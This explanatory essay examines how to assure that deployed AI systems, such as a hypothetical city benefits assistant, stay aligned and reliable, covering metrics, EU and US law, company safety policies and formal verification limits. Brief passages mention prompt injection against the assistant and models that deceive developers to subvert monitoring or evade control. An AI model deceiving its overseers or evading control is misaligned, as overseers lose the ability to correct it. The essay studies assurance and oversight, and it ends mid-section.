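# Showing that deployed AI systems stay aligned and reliable in complex social settings

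## What has to be shown, and why social settings make it hard

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system does what its developer or operator claims, and using that evidence to justify a level of confidence in the claim. Aviation and nuclear power have long had an equivalent. Most of the AI systems discussed here run on large language models, which learn from very large quantities of text and write text in response to users. Some of these systems only answer users, while others, called agents, use software tools over many steps to do things like edit files, send messages and buy things. A developer needs assurance before releasing such a system, and regulators and outside auditors need it more because they did not help build it. Assurance is difficult when many people, organisations and other AI systems use a system at the same time, because its behaviour then depends on them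 as well as on its design.

Suppose a city runs an assistant that advises residents on welfare benefits and handles one million conversations a month. The city licenses the language model from a developer and adds written instructions, a search tool that looks up the benefit rules, a filter on the replies and a memory of each resident's earlier conversations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar real system, a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

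Testing a model is different from testing the assistant built on it. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann (2026) define an AI model as the program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system as one or more models together with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. They warn that test results may depend substantially on the configuration, such as the tools, the memory and the length of the task. The developer tests the model, but residents use the system. If the city replaces the search tool, residents are using a new system built on the same model, and the developer's results may not apply to it.

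### The terms

A system is aligned if its behaviour matches a stated target, such as its developer's published rules together with its users' legitimate intentions. It is reliable if it does its task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues borrow from safety engineering to split reliability into consistency, robustness to disturbances, predictability of failure, and limits on how bad a failure can get. They keep all four separate from accuracy and don't study value alignment. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each of T tasks several times and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed and 0.64 if nine out of ten do. Because consistency is separate from accuracy, a task the system always fails scores 1, the same as a task it always completes. A resident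 needs answers that are correct as well as repeatable, so reliability in the ordinary sense has to include both. Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

A system can be reliable without being aligned, and vice versa. The assistant would be reliable but misaligned if it answered every question about housing benefit correctly on every run, but also asked each time for the resident's immigration status, which the city's published rules forbid. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, describe a grimmer case, in which a surveillance system works flawlessly for a government hunting dissidents. The assistant would be aligned but unreliable if it kept to every rule of conduct and pursued what the resident was after, but gave the wrong income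 limit in two runs out of ten when she rephrased the question. The distinction blurs if the published rules include "give correct information", since every mistake then also breaks a rule. It helps if the operator states beforehand which failures it will count as misalignment and which as unreliability.

Verification is checking a stated claim about a system against evidence. Formal verification is narrower and means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Casper and Mindermann pair verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" An assistant might meet its whole specification and still fail validation because the specification omits appeals, which residents often ask about. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, together with the evidence and argument for it. Monitoring is measuring a system's behaviour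 and effects once it is in use.

Much of the technical work on such checks falls under technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This work can identify where someone needs to intervene, inform a choice between policies, or make a policy enforceable, for example by giving outside auditors a robust way to evaluate a model whose internals they cannot see. While alignment research aims to make a system behave better, technical AI governance aims to help other people find out whether it does and act on the answer. The paper arranges the field's open problems in a grid, with capacities such as assessment, access and verification on one axis and the things they apply to (data, computing power, models and deployment) on the other.

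The benefits assistant belongs mostly in the deployment column, and outsiders know little about deployment. In the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) showed scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates how much developers disclose. The average score was 89 per cent for disclosure of systems' capabilities and 15 per cent for disclosure of their impacts. He acknowledged that some of this gap may be due to ignorance rather than secrecy, because nobody has a good way to assess impacts.

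### What a social setting adds

The city should give the assistant a thousand benefit questions with known answers and mark its replies. That test alone will not show whether the assistant is aligned and reliable, because its users want conflicting things, conversations run long, some users are AI systems, and the city changes in response to the assistant's advice.

The people affected by a city's benefits assistant have conflicting aims. A resident wants every payment she can get, while the finance office wants to pay only people who qualify. A landlord would like to know whether a tenant's housing benefit has come through, and a fraudster would like to know which answers on the form escape a check. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as calibration to the preferences, goals and needs of several parties at once. A test question usually has a single marked answer,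 which its author wrote with an honest resident in mind, but a fraudster can ask about declaring irregular income in the same words. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues that an AI that cannot tell honest users from ill-intentioned ones cannot fully help the first group without also helping the second. The city therefore has to decide how much help to withhold from everyone before a test can measure whether the assistant keeps to that decision.

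Longer conversations give an assistant more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that one reply in a thousand contains a mistake. If mistakes were independent, a conversation of 20 replies would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. With a million such conversations a month, roughly 20,000 would contain a mistake. Assuming independence can also understate the problem, because one mistake can cause others. If the assistant gets the size of the household wrong in its third reply, the error carries into every later figure. Some failures appear only over long interactions. Casper and Mindermann record suicides and other incidents among psychologically vulnerable people in which language models played a part, sometimes by confirming and supporting harmful beliefs. Tests made up of single questions cannot cover a resident who comes back every night in despair over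 a debt, partly because they do not test the assistant's memory of the earlier nights.

The assistant also has to deal with other AI systems. A resident may send her own agent to ask on her behalf, and a claims company may send thousands. These agents write differently from people, they do not tire, and their developers update them on dates the city does not know. Some may carry hidden instructions meant to hijack the assistant, an attack called prompt injection. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on mass filing taking time and labour, and that AI removes this barrier. A benefits office staffed for the number of appeals people file themselves could receive more lawful appeals than it can handle. Agents that each behave acceptably alone can also behave badly as a group, and testing the assistant by itself cannot rule this out.

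Finally, using the assistant changes the conditions under which the city tested it. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A program sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime, their presence leads to more recorded crime there, and the program then sends still more police. This loop can keep escalating even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The assistant could have a similar effect. If it recommends one hardship payment often enough, applications surge, the office falls behind or tightens its criteria, and advice that was correct in March is wrong in June. Residents also learn which phrasings get a useful answer and pass them on. The conversations the city collected before launch came from people who had never used the assistant, so they become less representative of its users every month.

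### The claim the city would have to support

"The assistant is safe" is too vague to check. A checkable version might read:

> The assistant tells an eligible person that they do not qualify, or breaks one of the city's published rules, in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations about the city's benefits. The claim covers conversations with residents, or with software acting for them, in any language the city supports. The city holds it with 95 per cent confidence for three months from the date of the evidence, or until the model, the instructions or the benefit rules change.

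The claim has five parts: a behaviour, a range of uses, a tolerated failure rate, a level of confidence and a period of validity. The city council chooses the numbers, and different numbers would also work as an illustration.

A person or a program must be able to recognise the behaviour in a transcript and count it. Counting it per conversation rather than per reply makes the claim account for conversation length. The uses covered include software acting for residents, so evidence from human users alone would not be enough.

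Großmann points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. A limit of one failure in 10,000 conversations, for example, permits 100 failures a month in a system that handles a million conversations a month. An overall rate can also hide failures concentrated in one group. If all 100 occurred in the 2 per cent of conversations held in one minority language, speakers of that language would face a rate of 1 in 200. An overall rate can hide severity too, and Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. A careful operator would probably state separate rates for different groups and for the most serious errors.

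Confidence of 95 per cent means the city's procedure would pass an assistant with a worse failure rate at most one time in twenty. The period of validity is needed because the assistant and the city affect each other. Three months is a guess about how fast the surroundings change, and the city could check it only by monitoring.

### Whether there is a target at all

Showing that a system stays aligned requires saying what counts as a failure. Großmann doubts that alignment, as people usually speak of it, has a target definite enough for that. If we judge a system by outcomes, then after any harm someone can reconstruct an intention that the system violated, since nobody can observe intentions directly. "Misaligned" then becomes a word for whatever went wrong. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2000. The AI did nothing wrong by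 the standards of the time, but if Transformers later caused severe harm, judging by outcomes would mean calling it misaligned in retrospect. He concludes that a target must be fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

Second, it is hard to settle on a target for alignment. People's values differ and conflict, and even one person's wishes can be read in several ways. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. If a resident asks how to claim one benefit when another would pay her more, her instruction conflicts with her interests. Values also change over time, and the AI itself may change them, an effect Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, after two years with the assistant,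 residents might stop expecting reasons for a refusal, and their satisfaction scores would rise although the service had not improved.

Against a broad claim, such as "the assistant is aligned with residents' values", the objection seems right. It has much less force against the claim in the previous section. Großmann himself grants that a narrow task can have an explicit target, and gives the example of restricting an agent to approved actions. Residents may disagree about justice as deeply as they like, and a transcript will still show whether the assistant asked for someone's immigration status. The shifting of values is a reason to put a date on the target and revise it openly. (Großmann has a further argument, that computational limits rule out general guarantees even for a fixed target, but that concerns proof rather than definition.)

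Writing down an alignment target doesn't settle who should write it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject two common targets, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that both fail to take seriously the need to justify the system to the people it affects. Instead, they propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. People with different moralities wouldn't have to agree on which one is true, only on a procedure they could all accept.

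Researchers have tested parts of such a process. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants, some of whom chose principles for an AI without knowing what position they would occupy. Those participants more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Schuster and Kilov report that most statements drew wide agreement, but two groups disagreed over whether the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, a question close to central for a benefits office.

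Großmann answers that the fair-process view moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but cities already settle budgets and benefit rules by procedures that most residents accept, and they could do the same here. Schuster and Kilov's objection is harder to answer. Even if the public has deliberated and voted on the principles and the training examples, the developer must still train a model on them, and the model learns a pattern that no voter could foresee or can fully inspect afterwards. In their example, a sentencing assistant with democratically chosen principles recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences, a result that voters had no chance to accept when they accepted the principles.

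Part of the gap comes from the principles themselves. General principles rarely determine how they should be applied, as Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, and the judgements that fill them in often appear only in the replies a model gives in deployment, so an audit of other text can miss the failures that matter. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators have when they judge which of two replies better fits a set of principles, and proposes ways to measure it. The city could apply the idea cheaply by having several caseworkers label the same conversations against the same rule. If they disagree about one conversation in ten, the rule is too loose to support a claim about one in ten thousand, and the council needs to rewrite it before testing starts.

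## What laws, standards and company policies require

As of early October 2026, none of the main laws or company policies on AI requires a developer to support a claim as complete as the one the city wrote for its benefits assistant. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it covers systems like the assistant and requires tests against thresholds set in advance. American state laws and the companies' own policies deal with catastrophes, and mostly require a company to write down how it manages the risk and then follow that plan.

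The AI Act classes a system as high-risk according to its use, and these uses include judging people's eligibility for public benefits. An assistant that only gives advice is a less clear case, but we assume here that it counts. The Act also covers general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that is under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

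The table compares these laws with the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, and with the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

| Instrument | Claim to support | Uses covered | Threshold | Evidence | Who checks, and when | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
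| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system performs consistently and its remaining risk is acceptable | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Metrics and probabilities that the provider fixes beforehand | Tests before release, monitoring data afterwards | Usually the provider, before release and throughout use; authorities can step in | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider has assessed and reduced systemic risks | Development, release and use of the model | No number in Article 55 | Evaluations, adversarial tests, incident reports | The EU's AI Office, at no fixed interval | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
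| Illinois SB 315 | The developer follows its own framework for catastrophic risk | Release and internal use of frontier models | The developer's own | Framework, report at each release, audit report | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | The developer's own | Framework, report at each release | No independent auditor | Up to $1 million; in New York up to $3 million for later violations |
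| White House Accord | Systems follow human intentions and values | The signatories' AI systems | None in law | The company's monitoring, outside assessment | An external auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, v2.2 | Safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Training and release of models | Tiers of capability | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and a responsible officer; outside review of procedure about once a year | Pause training (v3 dropped this pledge) |
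| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards minimise the risk of severe harm | Development and release of models | "High" and "Critical" capability | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An internal advisory group before release; the board can reverse decisions | Halt development at "Critical" |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system exists. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to test the system before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is the closest any of these laws comes to the city's "1 in 10,000", but the provider picks the thresholds. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", though the article doesn't say who judges it or what level is acceptable. It doesn't set a level of confidence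 either, so a provider that tested 200 conversations and one that tested 200,000 could both report that they had met the same threshold.

The provider has to consider the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including by a fraudster who asks how to declare irregular income. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. If claims companies' agents overwhelm the benefits office with lawful appeals, the provider could argue that no redesign of the assistant would help.

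Article 15 deals more directly with social settings. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, especially those caused by "interaction with natural persons or other systems". The article also covers feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after release. The assistant's advice can set off a surge of hardship applications even if the model never changes, and the feedback-loop rule would not cover that case.

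Monitoring might catch it, and Article 72 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this analysis should include interaction with other AI systems where relevant. (Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but are not themselves binding.) Together, Articles 9, 15 and 72 cover behaviour before release, in contact with people and other systems, and over time, and no other instrument in the table covers all three.

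Providers don't have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The Omnibus didn't roll back duties already in force, and it widened the AI Office's role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

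The extra time matters because methods for measuring accuracy and robustness are missing. Article 15 requires "appropriate" levels of both, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

### Duties attached to the largest models

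*Article 55* (activeMind.legal) sets separate duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, attack the models to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks across the EU, and report incidents. A provider can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. This clause puts the burden of proof on the provider but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

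Accounts differ on whether the EU requires outside evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the EU's Code of Practice requires it in some situations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Both can be right, since developers choose whether to sign the Code.

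The three American state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, so the Illinois text is a good guide to all of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* centers on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

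A law that measures harm one incident at a time will not cover harm that builds up over many conversations, even if the total grows very large. Suppose a benefits assistant wrongly turned away 100 eligible people a month, and each lost $5,000. The losses would reach $6 million in a year, but they would be spread over 1,200 people and as many conversations, so the assistant's errors would never qualify under such a law.

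A large developer in Illinois must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its mitigations and the risks from using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the state can fine it for not following its own framework. This gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to violate. California's law has the same weakness, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework there.

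State laws on frontier AI address the behaviour of deployed systems mainly by requiring incident reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the incidents the Illinois law defines involve harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This provision directly concerns misalignment, but it applies only once the developer has noticed the deception.

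Illinois is also the first American state to require a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assesses its internal controls. An auditor who can see unredacted records may well discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but a developer that ran the test could still pass the audit even if the test was poor.

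The 2025 version of California bill SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. That year's version of AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors.

### Voluntary promises

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Unlike the state laws, the pledge covers alignment in general, not only catastrophes, but it is much harder to check. Gabriel and Keeling's objection to human intentions as a target also applies, because a company monitoring whether the benefits assistant followed human intentions would first have to choose between the resident's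 intentions and the finance office's.

The companies' own policies are more specific. Anthropic's and OpenAI's both require certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The rules concern extreme harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI also lists five things it would want to be true of a possibly misaligned model, for example that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues found that these describe desired behaviour but set no measurable threshold.

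A company can also rewrite its own rules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards. Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and is built around what Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. That month, Semafor reported that the new version had dropped the pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Illinois will still allow developers to change their frameworks, but will require them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

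### How outside raters scored the company policies

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring by criterion, and two others reviewed all of it. The team rated only what the frameworks contained, not the companies' other publications or internal practice.

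The median score among the 12 companies was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent for version 2.2 of its policy, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best rule any of the 12 had on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to the difficulty of the science.

Scores were especially low for assurance processes, a term Stelling and colleagues use narrowly to mean affirmative evidence that a model is safe from loss of control when security measures and safeguards against misuse don't suffice. The median score was 6 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 30 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent for stating in numbers how well its safeguards against misuse had to work, for example by setting a maximum share of attacks that could get past them. Nine of the 12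 companies scored 10 per cent or less on looking for new kinds of risk after release, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

These ratings assess documents, so a careless company with a good policy would score higher than a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rankings depend a good deal on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5 and 20. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable, because anyone can check the frameworks for them.

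### Who should have to prove what, and when

The state laws allow a developer to release a frontier model on the day it publishes its report and don't require anyone to approve the evidence first. Many people who work on AI safety would like the developer to bear the burden of proof before release.

One argument for this is that the developer has the model, the training records and months to study them, while outside evaluators get very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, NPR reports, although according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, 20 are often necessary. If outsiders had to show that a model was dangerous, this lack of time would favour the developer. The other argument is that some harm cannot be undone. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler exploded at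 a German brewery in 1865, businessmen founded the inspection association that grew into the TÜV, Germany's system of independent safety inspection. They want AI to have inspectors before its first disaster.

AI evaluators have no accepted equivalent of the pressure gauge that a boiler inspector reads. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance, and called the situation "a mess". If the law demands proof that nobody can supply, regulators will have to either block every release or accept whatever paperwork the industry can produce. Blocking releases also does harm, since a city that waits for proof leaves some residents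 without payments that an AI assistant would have helped them claim.

Evaluators can already support some claims, which weakens the objection. Mallen himself thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. A law could therefore require evidence in stages and permit wider use as the evidence grows. The city might first have to show that the assistant answers a thousand known questions correctly. It could then run the assistant with caseworkers reading each reply before it goes out, and later open it to one district while counting errors. Establishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of conversations, so a law couldn't reasonably require that evidence on the first day, but it could require it before the city opens the assistant to everyone. At each stage the developer or the city would carry the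 burden of proof. The AI Act already provides for tests before release, optional tests in real-world conditions and monitoring afterwards, but it doesn't tie the number of users to the strength of the evidence.

Staged release suits harms that are frequent and correctable, such as a wrong answer about housing benefit, which the city can fix with a back payment. It is less useful for effects that appear only at scale, since a pilot in one district won't show whether the appeals office can cope with the whole city. It helps least with the catastrophes in the state laws, because a limited release without incident is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in ten million uses, and the first occurrence could already be the disaster. For these, the decision to release has to rest mostly on evidence gathered beforehand, and the objection that nobody knows how to measure the risk well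 enough still stands.

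## What proofs and statistics can guarantee

The city could support its claim about the benefits assistant with a mathematical proof or a statistical estimate. A proof would cover every conversation the assistant could ever have, including ones nobody thought to test, but at present nobody can prove a claim like the city's about a large language model. An estimate from a sample of conversations gives only the failure rate, with some stated confidence, but the city can make one without understanding how the model works. If the sample resembles real use, an estimate can support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations at a reasonable cost, but the cost becomes prohibitive for a limit of 1 in 10 million.

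### Why no procedure can check every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

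Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. One such property is "never asks a resident for her immigration status". Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it has this property. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, we write a new program that runs M on w without showing its output and, if M stops, asks for the resident's immigration status. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. For a different property, we replace the question with the behaviour of a program that differs from a do-nothing program in whether it has that property.

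*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One example program searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is unsettled, so nobody can currently certify it. Running the program for long enough will reveal a violation if there is one, but can never prove that there is none. A duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" is harder still to check. No general method can confirm even the violations, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later. The city can avoid that problem by setting a deadline.

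These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with programs designed to defeat the checker, and found that the difficulty came from the adversarial programs, not typical ones. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it leaves open whether someone can prove something about one particular program, such as the city's only assistant.

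### How hard it is to check a language model

Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and limited numerical precision. In principle, someone could test a model on every possible input, but this would take too much computation.

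In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Each unit in such a network outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and a checker may have to go through a huge number of them. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids this growth in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

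Transformers may be even harder to verify. Großmann, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that checking even simple properties of one kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In the kind they studied, which uses "unique hard attention", each attention step picks out a single position in the text. Commercial models blend information from many positions, so the result is about a simplified version of the assistant's model.

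Agarwal combines such results with a limit on testing. A checking procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time stays manageable as systems grow. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three properties over an unlimited range of inputs, although a procedure can have any two. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but may take exponential time. A tool that covers a bounded range of inputs is sound and tractable but cannot certify behaviour outside that range. A procedure that approves everything is complete and tractable but not sound.

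The argument for the limit on testing uses a toy system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except when x lies between those two values. A tester who asks nothing in that interval cannot tell them apart, so a sound tester has to reject both. Any n questions leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

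This example is weaker than it looks, because a tester who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can separate the two systems with one question, at x = 0.05, and a tester who can read θ needs no questions. The general proof works because it places the boundary after the tester has chosen the questions. Still, nobody knows where the boundary between good and bad behaviour lies in a model with billions of parameters, so real testers are closer to the situation in the proof than this criticism suggests.

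The city also doesn't need completeness, so it would accept a procedure that sometimes rejects a good assistant but never approves a bad one. Requiring proof today, however, would mean rejecting every assistant fluent enough to be useful.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether anyone can certify in advance that a system will stay safe after it modifies itself. Under some conditions on the modifications, whether a system keeps its safety status after the next one is a property of its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide it. This result assumes a system free to rewrite itself without limit, which is a poor description of a benefits assistant whose developer releases updates. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that the theorem can cease to apply when a system is restricted to a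 small, fixed set of permitted changes. For the city, the result is a reason to test again after every update, and its claim already expires when the model changes.

### Building systems that someone can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. They want developers to build AI from components with proven properties, rather than train an arbitrary system and try to verify it afterwards. They care most that the system always stops. If it does, and its inputs are at most L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output.

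That makes alignment decidable but not practical to decide. A message of 125 characters takes up about 1,000 bits, which can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹, different values. Pérez-Acle proves a related limit. If a rule covers only a program's first T steps, every case becomes decidable, but a checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs.

A filter is more practical. Melo and colleagues describe a judge program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a fixed, approved reply. The complete system is then guaranteed to satisfy the judge, however badly the underlying model behaves. Agents need an extra safeguard because they call the model in a loop that may never end, even though each call does. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps would solve this.

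How useful a filter is depends on how well its judge can recognise a bad reply. If the assistant tells a resident that she will receive $412 a month, a conventional program can recompute the figure from the benefit rules and block the reply if the two differ. Engineers can test that program thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct, but they can't write a similar program to recognise when a reply deepens a resident's despair over a debt. A second language model could act as the judge, but it would make mistakes of its own. Großmann also cites a proof by Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is also a worst-case result, but it means that filtering is not a general way around the hardness results.

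Engineers of safety-critical software have reached a similar design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. Following this advice, the city would calculate eligibility in ordinary software and use the language model mainly to ask questions and explain the result.

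*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach. A developer would supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof that the AI meets the specification within that world model. The proof could cover the consequences of the AI's actions as well as its outputs.

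A floor plan and some physics might supply most of the world model for a warehouse robot. The benefits assistant's world model would have to include residents who share phrasings that work, claims companies that change tactics after each refusal, and an office that tightens its criteria when applications surge. Nobody has a model that predicts such reactions well enough for a proof to rely on it. The specification would not stay fixed either, given Großmann's point that an AI in wide use can shift the values by which people judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals of this kind speculative.

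This objection seems decisive against proofs about social outcomes, but some useful guarantees can be proved without a model of society. A proof that the software never releases a resident's record without her login would hold whatever landlords, fraudsters and their agents typed, because it would depend only on the software and the machines running it. It wouldn't stop a landlord from pressing a tenant to log in and show him the screen. Engineers could also prove a guarantee that assumes the office receives at most 500 appeals a day. By counting the appeals, the city would know when the guarantee no longer applied.

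### What passing a test establishes

Without a proof, the city has to use the conversations it has examined to infer how the assistant will behave in those it hasn't. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, which in statistics means whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation.

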